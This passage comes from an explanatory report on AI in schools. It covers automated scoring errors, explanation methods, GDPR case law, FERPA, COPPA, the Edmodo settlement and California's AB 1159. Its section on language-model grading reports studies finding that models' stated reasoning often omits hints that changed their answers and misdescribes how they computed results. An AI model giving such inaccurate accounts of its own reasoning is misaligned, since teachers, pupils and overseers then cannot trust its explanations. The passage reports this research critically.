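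A group of 35 lawmakers from both parties asked the state to require parental consent and to tell the public more about how the program works. They also worried about model drift, in which a model's behaviour changes as the company retrains it. Angel called this "a complete misunderstanding" because the test does not change during a school year. His answer covers a child's progress within one year, but not a comparison between first and second grade, since the company may have changed the model over the summer.

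In November, Willis (2026) reported in *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training* that the state's proposed privacy rule would permit some AI training and would not apply to existing contracts. The rule may therefore not affect the contract that started the dispute.

### The wrong scores in Massachusetts

In the summer of 2025, a third-grade teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, compared her pupils' state test essays with their preliminary scores and found that some of the scores made no sense. She told her principal, who told the district. NBC10 Boston reported that an assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, then read about 1,000 essays. She found that the scoring software had given zero to an essay that deserved six points out of seven, and she could see no "rhyme or reason" in it.

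The state's testing contractor, Cognia, identified about 1,400 wrongly scored essays across 145 districts. Cognia rescored them all, and the state corrected the districts' data in August. The public explanation was a "temporary technical issue", from which a parent can learn almost nothing.

The software had been trained on essays that people had scored, and people gave a second reading to 10% of the essays it marked. If they chose that 10% at random, it should have included about 140 of the wrong scores. Either nobody acted on the mismatches in time, or the fault came after the check, for example when a computer passed the scores on. Because the teacher knew her pupils and could read their essays, she caught what the official check missed.

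### Three kinds of explanation

A company can explain a score in several ways. It can publish general documentation of how its model works, as Amira Learning does. It can show how much each factor contributed to one pupil's score. Or it can tell the pupil what would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation.

A made-up reading test shows the difference. Suppose the score is 0.6 times the number of words a pupil reads correctly per minute plus 0.4 times the percentage of comprehension questions answered correctly, and the pass mark is 60. One girl reads 50 words correctly per minute and gets 70% on comprehension.

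| | Her result | Her points | Average result | Average points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words correct per minute (× 0.6) | 50 | 30 | 60 | 36 | −6 |
| Comprehension (× 0.4) | 70% | 28 | 65% | 26 | +2 |
| Total | | 58 | | 62 | −4 |

The general documentation is the formula, which is the same for every pupil. The last column is the breakdown for this girl: her speed lowered her score by six points compared with the average pupil, and her comprehension raised it by two. The counterfactual is that she would have passed with a speed of 54 words per minute or a comprehension score of 75%.

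The counterfactual is the most useful to her parents because it suggests what to check. If the software failed to recognise four words a minute that she had read correctly, perhaps because of her accent, she should have passed. A teacher could find out by listening to the recording.

General documentation can be poor even when a company publishes a formula. Amira Learning's guide gives a formula for prosody, which is how expressively a child reads. It adds measures of smoothness, pitch variation and pauses per minute, then subtracts a measure of inconsistency. Taken literally, this gives a child who pauses ten times a minute ten extra points, on a scale that ends at 4.99. The guide also gives a conflicting definition of the pause measure, under which more pauses produce a lower number. The inconsistency measure is 1 for a typical reader and 0 for an unusual one, so subtracting it penalises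 the typical reader. The software presumably calculates something more sensible. The prosody score only supplements the main score, but a teacher who used the guide to explain it to a parent would get it wrong.

### Why a language model has no such formula

Many of the marking assistants that start-ups sell use general-purpose language models to grade essays. Such a model turns the essay into numbers, passes them through many layers of calculation, and produces a probability for each word or symbol that could come next. The grade is the next symbol it writes. In a sense this is also a formula, but none of its billions of weights is the weight for "organisation" or "use of evidence". The model may also give a different grade if the teacher submits the same essay again.

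Researchers can estimate how much each input contributed to a score without examining the model's internal workings. One common method, SHAP, measures how the score changes when different combinations of inputs are missing. For the made-up reading test, it would give the −6 and +2 in the table. For an essay, the inputs are words or sentences, and removing them produces broken text that no pupil would write. The model's scores for broken text may be poor evidence of how it graded the original.

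In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to trace the calculations inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of their prompts, and even those insights came from studying a simplified copy that captured only part of what the model did. Most of their examples were also much shorter than a school essay.

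A teacher can ask the model to justify its grade, and it will usually write a sensible paragraph about structure and evidence. But this paragraph is also generated text, and it may not describe how the model reached the grade. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, however, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

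Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, have a similar problem. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its working only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In marking, the equivalent of a hint could be the pupil's name, the length of the essay or a teacher's remark that the class is weak. These are old models and newer ones may do better, but a school would have to test that.

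Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, had a language model score middle-school pupils' written answers in science. The model often took shortcuts, such as treating a mention of a rise in temperature as evidence that the pupil understood why it happened. Its scores matched those of human graders about a third of the time when it used scoring rules it had generated, and just over half the time when it used rules written by people. Good rules therefore help, but they don't guarantee that the model follows them.

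Counterfactual explanations are more reliable than the other kinds. A teacher can add a missing quotation to the essay, submit both versions several times and see whether the grade rises. This shows what affects the model's grading without requiring the teacher to inspect the model or trust the explanation it generates. However, the test only covers changes the teacher thinks of trying, and a pupil's family usually has no access to the software.

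### Trade secrets and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

A company that could explain a score might still refuse because its method is a trade secret. The EU's Court of Justice considered this conflict in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment. The GDPR gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

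The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, in a form the customer could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be, telling the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

The court ruled that a company cannot withhold information simply by calling it a trade secret, but the customer has no automatic right to see it. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much to disclose. The court also ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret.

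Under the judgment, a parent in the EU whose child failed an exam marked entirely by software could ask which of the child's data the software used and how they led to the result. The reasons a chatbot writes for its own grade might not satisfy the court's test, since they may not describe how it produced the grade. The parent would not get the source code, and an explanation does not by itself change the mark.

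The right also has limits that matter more in schools than in banking. It applies only to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Failing a pupil on an entrance exam probably qualifies, but assigning a pupil to a reading group may not. The right may not apply if a teacher really makes the decision. The same court narrowed this exception in 2023, ruling in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be a decision if someone else relies heavily on it.

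Dun & Bradstreet was also the controller of the customer's data. The controller of a pupil's data is normally the school, so a parent would have to ask the school for an explanation, and the school may know no more about the model than the parent does. The answer could also come too late to help the pupil. The Austrian court referred the case in 2022, and a pupil who waited three years for an explanation of a first-grade reading test would be in fourth grade. Parents in New Mexico cannot use the judgment against a school there.

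### Whether testing and appeals matter more

Some people think explanations get too much attention. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors rightly use treatments that work even when nobody fully understands why, and that well-tested accuracy can matter more than explainability. Teachers cannot always explain their marks either. Amira Learning argues in its guide that human scorers are biased by what they already know about a child, while its models have no information about the child's background. On this view, a parent needs proof that a test is accurate and a person who can correct mistakes.

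The Massachusetts case supports this view. Nobody there got a proper explanation, but the pupils still got the right scores because a teacher could read the essays and the state gave districts time to object. A detailed breakdown of each score might have helped Crocker-Roberge find the fault sooner.

A good average is not enough to show that a test is accurate, though, because it can hide a higher error rate for some pupils. Suppose that a reading test is right for 95% of 1,000 pupils, of whom 100 are still learning English. The 50 errors could be split between 36 of the 900 fluent speakers (4%) and 14 of the 100 learners (14%). The test would then be more than three times as likely to be wrong about the learners, which is what some parents in Albuquerque fear.

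In 2020, Amira Learning tested for bias on a few hundred children per task. It looked for questions that children of equal ability answered differently depending on their gender or ethnicity, found such differences in no more than 5% of questions for any comparison, and removed those questions. But this method can miss bias caused by speech recognition. If the program mishears a child's accent throughout the test, it will underestimate the child's ability, and the individual questions may then look fair.

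A more direct test is to have people score the same recordings without seeing the machine's result, and to report the errors for each group. ROAR, a reading assessment from Stanford University, publishes a comparison of this kind, which found close agreement between automated and manual timing of one task. Comparing one automated test with another is less informative. When children took both Amira's new test and the older Istation one, the correlation between the results was 0.89 across all grades but only 0.60 in kindergarten (1 would be perfect agreement). The lower figure doesn't show which test was wrong, but it suggests caution about relying on a single score for a five-year-old.

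Casap argues in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* that blanket bans could deprive children of early help with reading, in a state that has been under a court order since 2018 to do better by its most disadvantaged pupils. That would be a serious loss, although DIBELS and paper tests can also find struggling readers. Supporters of the program also point to results in Albuquerque, which reported its highest reading scores since at least 2021 after a year with Amira, with 34% of first graders and 39% of second graders proficient. But the district measured those scores with Amira itself, in the new test's first year, so some of the rise could come from the change of test.

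Appeals have weaknesses too. Someone must first suspect that a score is wrong, and a parent who sees only "1.1" has little reason to. The reviewer also has to know how to check a score, and few of the teachers CDT surveyed had learned to do this. Amira lets teachers override its scores, and the 2026 teachers' union terms require human review, but a busy teacher may simply approve the software's score. Reviewers would be more independent if they listened to the recording or read the essay before seeing that score.

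Good testing and a working appeal probably protect pupils more than an explanation does when the score comes from a reading check that a teacher can easily repeat. Pupils need all three when a score decides whether they pass a grade or enter a school, and the EU AI Act classifies such scoring systems as high-risk. Even for a reading check, parents should be able to learn what the software measured and what would have changed the result, because otherwise they won't know what to appeal against.

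An appeal also needs evidence, so deleting recordings to protect pupils' privacy can make appeals less fair. Essays stay on file, but Albuquerque's recordings are deleted after 48 hours, probably before most parents have seen a score. In districts that save no audio, nobody can check whether the program misheard a pupil. Angel had a point that faster deletion gives teachers less time to listen. A district could keep test recordings until a short appeal deadline has passed, bar the company from training on them, and then require the company to delete them.

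## United States federal law and the Edmodo case

Two main federal laws protect children's data on school platforms. FERPA, passed in 1974, binds schools, and COPPA, passed in 1998, binds companies. Neither gives families the right to sue over a violation, so public authorities decide whether to enforce them.

| | FERPA | COPPA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Schools that take federal education money | Commercial online services aimed at children, or that know they collect children's data |
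| Whose data | Pupils of any age | Children under 13 |
| Which data | Education records | Personal information collected online from the child |
| Who enforces it | Department of Education | FTC and state attorneys general |
| Main penalty | Loss of federal money | Fines, up to $50,120 per violation in 2023 |

FERPA and COPPA do not cover every school or company that collects student data. FERPA applies only to schools that receive federal education money, and most private schools take none. It may therefore not apply to Alpha School, the example that opens the critique of FERPA in *Logged In, Left Behind* (Clarke, 2026). Alpha School is a private chain that charges up to $40,000 a year and teaches through AI software that records every click. COPPA generally exempts nonprofits such as Khan Academy.

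### What FERPA lets parents see and correct

An education record is a document or file that is "directly related to a student" and maintained by a school or someone acting for the school. A grade in the district's database qualifies. An AI tutor's chat log probably does too if the tutoring company keeps it under a school contract.

Information about a student counts as an education record only if someone maintains it. In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), a mother objected to pupils marking each other's work and calling out the scores. The Supreme Court ruled that these marks were not yet education records, and suggested that a school maintains a record when it keeps it in something like a filing cabinet or a permanent database. On that reasoning, a chat that the software deletes immediately may never become an education record, and the parents would have no right to see it.

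Telemetry is harder to classify. In *Strengthening Federal Requirements for AI-Related Student Data Privacy and Governance*, a policy memo about universities, Langevine (2026) calls activity logs from platforms such as Canvas a "gray zone" because schools do not always treat them as part of a student's record. Hurkadli and Stewart write that a company could, for example, train an AI model on data about how long a student lingers on a page.

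A school must let a parent inspect an education record within 45 days of a request. The parent can ask for a correction if the record is inaccurate or misleading, and can have a hearing if the school refuses. The school generally needs the parent's signed consent before it discloses identifiable information from the record. These rights pass to the student at 18, or earlier if the student starts college.

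FERPA's right to a correction is of limited use against AI scoring. Parents can use it to fix a mark that someone entered wrongly, but not to argue that the work deserved a better one. The Massachusetts essay that software scored zero instead of six does not clearly fit either case. FERPA also does not entitle anyone to an explanation of how software produced a score.

FERPA also restricts how schools share records, but it does not limit how much they collect. A school that logs every keystroke does not violate FERPA's consent rules if it shares the logs with nobody.

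### The school official exception

FERPA lets "school officials" see student records without parental consent if they have a legitimate educational interest. The Department of Education's regulations allow a school to treat an outside company as a school official. Without this exception, schools would need a signed form from every parent for every product, which would make online software impractical. The company must perform a service that the school would otherwise use its own employees for. The school must directly control how the company uses and maintains the records, and the company may use or disclose them only for purposes the school has authorised. Each year, the school must tell parents whom it counts as a school official and what it counts as a legitimate educational interest.

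Clarke objects that a school can meet these conditions with a clause in a contract and then do little to supervise the company. The regulations do not define "direct control", and the phrase describes a school's relationship with a caretaker better than its relationship with Google.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023), which settled a COPPA case against the classroom platform Edmodo, defines direct control more concretely, as having a means to review a child's information, stop its further use and have it deleted. This definition binds only Edmodo and does not interpret FERPA, but it shows what abilities a school would need for direct control.

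If the girl with the *Macbeth* essay uses a tutoring app under a school contract, her teacher can read the conversation, and the school can close her account and order the app company to delete her data. The school therefore passes the test for the app company. But OpenAI may also have her question in its 30-day log, which the school cannot see, and the school can request deletion only through the app company. Zero data retention would normally leave no log to control, but not every app or model qualifies for it.

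On a strict reading, the school does not directly control the copy held by the model developer, but on a more lenient reading it does so through a chain of contracts, as organisations do with most things they outsource. The lenient reading is probably closer to current practice, but it holds only if each contract passes on the school's instructions. A district that signs directly with the model developer is in a stronger position because it can negotiate deletion itself.

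Under either reading, the condition concerns the records, so the school does not have to control the model's design. When Google added a Gemini tab to Classroom in August 2026, it changed what pupils saw but did not necessarily take the records out of the schools' control.

Under the exception, a provider may not use identifiable records to train a general-purpose model unless the school has authorised it. This limit does not apply to de-identified data. Clarke calls the standard for de-identification minimal and describes it as removing a set of identifiers. The regulations require somewhat more, since whoever releases the data must reasonably determine that nobody could identify the student using other available information. But no regulator checks that judgement in advance, and a long record of a child's clicks and mistakes can be distinctive enough to identify the child.

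### Why families cannot sue under FERPA

In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), a former student sued because a university employee had discussed allegations of sexual misconduct against him with the state's teacher certification office. A jury awarded him $450,000 for the FERPA violation. The Supreme Court overturned this part of the award by seven votes to two. It reasoned that FERPA tells the Secretary of Education which schools not to fund, and that Congress had not clearly given individual students rights they could enforce in court.

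A parent can instead complain to the Department of Education, which investigates and seeks voluntary compliance. Clarke notes that the department had never imposed a financial penalty as of 2025, perhaps because the penalty is so large. Taking federal money away from a district would hurt the pupils whose privacy the district had failed to protect, so the threat is not very believable.

FERPA has one sanction that applies to companies. If a provider improperly discloses student records or fails to destroy them when it should, the Department of Education can bar the school from giving it access to records for at least five years. The Los Angeles district's standard contract contains a similar ban. Such a ban could ruin a small app, but it would hurt a school that runs on Google Classroom at least as much as it would hurt Google.

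### COPPA and the 2025 amendments

COPPA requires a company to notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent before it collects personal information online from a child under 13. Parents can review what the company has collected, refuse further collection and have the data deleted. The FTC sets out the details in a rule, and its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended that rule for the first time since 2013. The amendments took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them.

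The most important change for AI is that a company must now obtain separate parental consent before giving a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC counts a disclosure as integral if it is necessary to provide what the customer asked for. It excludes disclosures for advertising, in exchange for payment, or "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies". A tutoring app can therefore send a 12-year-old's question to OpenAI to get an answer without separate consent. It would need that consent to give OpenAI the same question for training a model, and it could not deny the child access if the parent refused.

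This rule has a gap, because a company that trains its own model on children's data does not disclose the data to a third party by doing so. The company still needs ordinary consent for the training, but it can request that together with consent for its other uses of the data. Amira Learning has trained its speech recognition on pupils' recordings, and it would fall into this gap if it did the training itself.

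COPPA also treats a recording of a child's voice as personal information, and did so before the 2025 amendments added biometric identifiers to the definition. Amira's point in the New Mexico dispute that it never makes voiceprints is therefore irrelevant to whether COPPA covers its recordings. A company can collect a recording without parental consent only if it collects no other personal information with it, uses it solely to respond to the child's request and deletes it immediately. A reading test that stores a recording under a child's name does not qualify for this exception.

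A company may keep a child's information only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose it was collected for, and never indefinitely. It must publish a written policy that gives the purpose, the business need and a timeframe for deletion. The rule sets no maximum number of days. This is a problem when deletion is tied to the end of the contract, as it is at MagicSchool, because a district that renews every year could postpone deletion throughout a child's time in elementary school.

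Companies also need a written security programme. They must put someone in charge of it, assess the risks at least once a year, test their safeguards and get written assurances from other companies that receive the data. The rule lets companies choose their safeguards and does not specifically require multi-factor authentication.

According to Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement*, the FTC announced in February 2026 that it would not act against companies that collect children's data to verify their ages without first getting consent, provided they follow the rest of the COPPA rule.

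### When a school can consent for parents

Schools have long given COPPA consent in parents' place, but the rule doesn't mention this power. It comes from an explanation that the FTC published with the original rule in 1999, and from later guidance. In 2024, the FTC proposed writing it into the rule. It left the provision out of the final version because the Department of Education had said it intended to amend its FERPA regulations, and the FTC wanted to avoid a conflict.

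*A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the FTC's explanation "somewhat unusual, though not implausible" and noted that the proposal would also have required schools and companies to set out their responsibilities in a contract. The Public Interest Privacy Center's *Webinar on New COPPA Rule and PIPC's Initial Thoughts* was harsher, calling the explanation "a flimsy excuse" and arguing that possible changes to FERPA should not delay protection for children. The FTC's caution looked less reasonable by spring 2026 than it had in April 2025, as Clarke wrote that spring that FERPA had last been significantly amended in 2011.

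The FTC continues to apply its existing guidance. K-12 Dive reported that a district can still consent if the company uses the data only for educational, non-commercial purposes. This rules out uses such as advertising, but leaves unclear whether a company may use pupils' answers to improve the product their school bought. A better reading program helps pupils and also helps the company sell to other districts. The 2024 proposal would have allowed companies to improve the service the school had authorised. Without that provision, a company that makes such improvements and a parent who objects can both claim that the guidance supports them.

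### The case against Edmodo

The Edmodo case shows the risk of a company leaving consent to teachers. Edmodo offered online classrooms where teachers could set assignments, give quizzes and message pupils. Any teacher could open a free account without involving the school, and schools and districts could pay for another version. Edmodo estimated that about 600,000 American children under 13 used the platform in 2020.

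In May 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice sued Edmodo on behalf of the FTC. The department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023) alleges that the company collected pupils' names and email addresses, and at various times their phone numbers and dates of birth. Pupils could add their school, location and a photograph. The platform automatically recorded IP addresses, cookies and device details.

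From at least 2018 until September 2022, Edmodo used some of these data to show advertisements in the free version and let its advertising partners collect pupils' IP addresses. The complaint calls the advertising contextual, meaning based on the page rather than on a profile of the child. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Permanent Injunction Imposed On Online Education Platform Company Edmodo, LLC*, calls it "targeted". The advertisements broke the rules even if they were only contextual, because a school can consent only to educational uses.

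Edmodo also had no policy for deleting data until March 2020, and it held about 36 million student accounts, only one million of which were active that year. It then began deleting accounts after two years of inactivity, but the government alleged that Edmodo had never shown why it needed the data for that long.

A teacher who signed up for Edmodo saw a line of small print stating that she agreed to the terms of service and privacy policy, but she did not have to open either. Under a paragraph at the bottom of the second page of the terms, she was "solely responsible" for complying with COPPA and had to get written consent from every parent. The paragraph offered a sample permission slip and more information about the law, but the links to both were missing. Schools that bought the paid version signed a contract stating that they had any consent they needed.

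The government considered two defences that Edmodo might raise. If Edmodo relied on teachers to consent on parents' behalf, it had not clearly told teachers what it collected, and they could not approve advertising. If Edmodo expected teachers to collect consent from parents, it had not properly explained this to them or checked whether any of them did it. Some schools told parents that the platform had no advertisements, probably because they trusted the company.

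The FTC described the case as the first in which it alleged that a company had violated the FTC Act by dealing unfairly with schools. This part of the case may matter most to teachers, because it means that a provider remains legally responsible for consent under COPPA even if its terms assign that responsibility to the teacher.

Edmodo settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the court approved the order. The order set a penalty of $6 million, about $10 for each child under 13 who used the platform in 2020, but suspended it because Edmodo could not pay. The suspension was based on a financial statement that covered Edmodo but not NetDragon, the Chinese company that had bought it in 2018. Edmodo had already stopped operating in the United States during the investigation, so the order's rules for future conduct would matter there only if it returned.

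Those rules are still useful as a model for other providers. To rely on a school's consent, Edmodo would need a written agreement that lists the data and their uses, limits those uses to education and leaves the school in direct control. A named person would have to confirm that they had the authority to sign for the school, which would rule out a teacher acting alone. Edmodo would have to delete children's data within a year of the school's contract ending, unless the school asked for a different period.

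The U.S. Department of Justice also required Edmodo to destroy any models or algorithms developed with children's data collected without valid consent, and to confirm this under penalty of perjury within 90 days. The complaint concerned advertising, and the order does not establish that Edmodo had built any such model. For an AI company, losing a model could be far more expensive than a fine. Requiring a company to destroy its models also addresses the problem that deleting a child's data after training leaves the trained model intact.

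### Lawsuits under other laws

Families who want to sue must rely on another law. In August 2026, four pupils from public schools in Spokane, Washington, filed a proposed class action against Microsoft. Law360's *Microsoft Harvests K-12 Student Data, Class Action Claims* reports that they accuse the company of using its partnerships with schools in the state to collect and profit from large amounts of personal student data, in violation of state and federal law. The products at issue include Microsoft 365 and Minecraft Education, a classroom version of the video game.

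The allegations remain unproven, and Microsoft has asked a Washington state court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *Microsoft Says Students' Data-Mining Allegations Fall Short*, the company argues that the pupils had no reasonable expectation of privacy and that federal law pre-empts, or overrides, some of their claims.

The privacy argument is somewhat persuasive because pupils generally know that a school can look at school accounts. But a pupil who expects a teacher to read an essay does not necessarily expect a software company to profit from it. If Microsoft collected only what it needed to run the products, that distinction would not help the pupils much.

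The pre-emption argument could affect many more families. COPPA bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with it, and companies have used this clause against state privacy claims before. In 2023, a federal appeals court ruled in a case against Google that COPPA does not block state claims based on conduct that COPPA also forbids. A Washington state court doesn't have to follow that ruling. If it accepted a broad version of the argument, pupils could lose their claims under state law, and COPPA itself gives them no right to sue.

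Another lawsuit of this kind led to a settlement. *Class Action Accuses PowerSchool of 'Extreme Invasion' of Student Privacy* describes a 2023 suit over Naviance, a college and career planning platform that PowerSchool had acquired. The students alleged that analytics software had tracked their confidential communications. They relied partly on eavesdropping laws and the federal Stored Communications Act, which protects electronic messages. *$17.25M PowerSchool Settlement Resolves Class Action* reports that PowerSchool and other defendants, including Chicago's school board, agreed to pay $17.25 million, and that a judge gave preliminary approval in February 2026.

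The settlement is nearly three times Edmodo's suspended penalty, but it covers everyone in the country who logged in to Naviance as a student during a period of more than four years. If two million people were eligible and all of them claimed, each would get less than $9, even before lawyers' fees. A settlement also leaves open whether the tracking was illegal, so other providers learn little about what the law allows.

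### Reform and the Department of Education

Clarke's proposal, one of many to fix FERPA, is for Congress to hold providers to the same duties as schools, bar them from training commercial models on student data, and let the FTC enforce these rules. FTC enforcement would address FERPA's main weakness, because the FTC can act against a company without taking money from a school. Clarke also wants companies to test whether anyone could re-identify students from their data before treating it as de-identified.

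Langevine proposes instead that the Department of Education require universities to publish what their AI systems collect and to commission independent audits every two or three years. Universities that refused could lose federal funding. Audits could reveal practices not disclosed in privacy policies, but the plan relies on a kind of penalty that the Department has never used under FERPA, and it needs a functioning Department to carry it out.

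In March 2025, President Trump ordered the Secretary of Education to begin closing the Department as far as the law allows. According to Hurkadli and Stewart, by September 2026 the administration was moving, closing or redeploying parts of the Department, including the Student Privacy Policy Office, which handles FERPA complaints, and the Office of Educational Technology. The Department's existing AI guidance supports responsible use in general terms, but Langevine points out that it sets no requirements for consent, data retention or sharing with other companies.

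The Department still pursues some FERPA cases. In March 2025, it opened an investigation into California's education department over claims that schools were hiding records about pupils' gender identity from their parents. Enforcement therefore depends partly on the administration's priorities, and data retention by chatbots may not rank high among them.

The main proposal in Congress on children's data is COPPA 2.0, which would extend protection to teenagers under 17, broaden the definition of personal information and restrict profiling. It was still a bill when Hurkadli and Stewart wrote in September 2026. They complain that the wider package of bills does not require companies to design safe products. For student privacy, COPPA's current age limit may be the more urgent problem, since most middle and high school pupils are too old to be covered.

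The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking advisers to draft a national standard to override them. The draft was supposed to spare state laws on child safety and on how state governments buy and use AI. Much of student privacy law might fall under these exceptions, but a general limit on training AI with personal data might not. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so an override requires Congress or a court.

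### One national rule or fifty

A single national rule would give a pupil in Ohio the same protection as one in California, and it would be cheaper to follow. Shumaker counts roughly 130 state student privacy statutes, so a start-up selling nationwide needs a good deal of legal advice, which Google can afford more easily. Small districts would benefit because they could rely on the law for basic terms instead of negotiating them with each supplier.

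The argument for leaving room for state laws is mostly about speed and enforcement. Congress passed FERPA when schools kept records on paper, and it has still not extended COPPA to teenagers, whom many state laws already cover. States also act as a second enforcer, and in the Illuminate Education case they obtained money from the company while the FTC did not. If a national rule removed state enforcement and the federal agency then lost its staff, families could have less protection even if the law were clearer.

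Congress could avoid this by setting a national minimum and letting states go further. Providers would still face different state rules, so they would save less money than under full pre-emption. But a ban on training commercial models with student data, a uniform deletion deadline and protection up to age 18 would cover much of what the stricter states want and give them less reason to write their own versions. Full pre-emption would be easier to defend if the federal rule were at least as strong as the state laws it replaced and families could enforce it themselves, but FERPA and COPPA currently meet neither condition.

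## State law and California's ban on selling student data

California was the first state to regulate education technology companies directly. Its Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA), passed in 2014, bans them from selling students' data, but many companies claimed it did not apply to them. In September 2026, the state enacted Assembly Bill 1159, which covers more companies, restricts AI training on student data and lets families sue.

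### What SOPIPA bans and permits

SOPIPA applies to the operator of a website, app or online service who knows that it is used primarily for school purposes and was designed and marketed for them. Under the law's text, *SB 1177* (LegiScan, 2014), an operator may not sell a pupil's information and may build a profile of a pupil only for school purposes. It also may not use information from the school product to target advertisements, whether in that product or on other websites. A maths app may record that a boy struggles with fractions and give him more of them, but it may not use that record to advertise a tutoring course to his parents.

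The ban on sale has an exception for mergers and acquisitions. A company that buys an operator can receive the operator's student data, but SOPIPA still applies to those data.

The law lets companies use identifiable information to maintain, develop, improve or diagnose the product that collected it. They may use de-identified data to improve their other educational products and to advertise how well a product works. When the law was written in 2014, improving a product might have meant rewriting a question that confused pupils, but it can now mean training a model on their answers, which the law does not mention.

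FERPA binds only recipients of federal education money, but a state can regulate any business that operates there. California does so through SOPIPA, which is part of its Business and Professions Code. Future of Privacy Forum's *Targeted Advertising and SOPIPA* (2016) explains that the law covers operators even if they have no contract with a school. Pupils therefore have the same protection when a teacher signs up for a free app without the school's involvement, whereas under FERPA's school official exception their protection depends on the school controlling the company. SOPIPA also has no exception for consent, so a company cannot sell a child's data even if a parent clicks "I agree".

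### The claim that a product is not for schools

A company could escape SOPIPA by failing any part of the definition. If adults also used its product, it could say schools were not the primary users. If it had designed the product for everyone and then marketed it to schools, it could say the product was not both designed and marketed for schools. In a letter supporting AB 1159, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2025), the bill's sponsor, complained that companies made these arguments even while pitching to districts and setting up booths on campuses. The Markup's *California tried to protect students' data. Tech companies found loopholes* cites Duolingo, a language app that has a version for schools but is also popular with adults.

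AB 1159 deletes "primarily" and changes "designed and marketed" to "designed or marketed". Under the signed text in GovBuddy's *AB 1159* (2026), general-audience products remain exempt only if the company neither designed nor marketed them for school purposes.

Under the old definition, for example, OpenAI needed only to point to ChatGPT's many adult users. Under the new one, that doesn't help, because OpenAI certainly knows that pupils use ChatGPT for schoolwork. The outcome now depends on whether OpenAI designed or marketed ChatGPT for schools, which would be hard to deny for any edition it offers to them.

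The ordinary version of ChatGPT is probably still exempt. In its analysis of the bill, *Student personal information* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection could not see how general-purpose websites would be "swept in". OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in 2025, but the law does not settle whether one feature for students brings the whole product under it. If the girl with the *Macbeth* essay asked ordinary ChatGPT for help at home, SOPIPA would probably not protect her, even in California.

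The new law is more likely to cover the sports app TeamSnap. The Markup reports that Jen King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, had to join TeamSnap to follow her 12-year-old son's cross-country team. The app asked for her birth date, gender and phone number, and already listed her son's name, email and birth date. TeamSnap also serves clubs outside schools, so under the old definition the company could argue that school use was not the app's primary purpose. An aide to Dawn Addis, the assemblymember who wrote AB 1159, said the new law would "most likely" cover the app if the company markets it to schools, the school directs pupils to use it and the school sponsors the team. The law could then protect the boy's data on his school team but not at a weekend running club.

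TeamSnap's privacy policy also shows why a ban on "selling" can be hard to apply. The company says it has not sold personal information for money, but that its use of tracking technologies may count as a sale under California's general privacy law. SOPIPA does not define selling, but its separate limits on disclosing data would probably apply to such tracking if the law covers the app.

AB 1159 also extends the definition of an operator to "an entity working on behalf of the operator". The wider definition could include OpenAI when its model answers questions for a tutoring app, if OpenAI knows the app is for schools. FERPA applies to a model supplier only through a chain of contracts, so the extension may be one of the bill's most useful changes for pupils.

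### The AI training ban and its weak point

AB 1159 bars operators from using identifiable student data to train generative AI or develop any AI system. California's definition of training includes testing, validating and fine-tuning, and its definition of AI is broad enough to cover speech recognition and adaptive practice programs. An operator may still use a student's own record to choose that student's next exercise.

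However, AB 1159 keeps the 2014 permission to use data for "developing" and "improving" the operator's own product, and that permission applies to all of the bans, including the new one on AI training. A tutoring company could argue that training its own model on pupils' chats improves its product. The bill's history weakens that argument. The Senate Committee on Education's *Student personal information* (2026) describes an exception for training that served school purposes and benefited the school, and lawmakers removed it before the final vote. They would have had little reason to do so if companies could rely on the older permission. A court may still have to decide, because the older permission remains in the law.

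Companies can also get around the ban by using de-identified data, although the bill makes this harder. The company must ensure that nobody could reasonably link the data to a particular student, household or school. It must also let the district review its de-identification method before it uses the data, and it cannot use the data if the district finds the method inadequate. But districts do not have to review the method, and if they don't, the company can use the data anyway. A small district is unlikely to employ anyone who could judge, for example, whether a recording of a six-year-old's voice is anonymous.

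The College Board, which runs the SAT, said the ban would effectively deny Californians educational tools that use AI responsibly. That is exaggerated, because a company can train a model on other data and sell it in California. Still, if Amira Learning cannot train on Californian pupils' voices, its reading program might make more mistakes with their accents, unless the company pays volunteers for recordings.

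The bill also bars operators from knowingly collecting information about a pupil's immigration status, sexual or reproductive health, sexual orientation or gender identity. Operators can easily comply on a registration form, but it is harder in a chatbot, where a pupil can type that her father has no visa. The word "knowingly" probably protects an operator that has not noticed the message, but what the operator must do once its safety filter has flagged the message is less clear.

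### One public enforcement action in ten years

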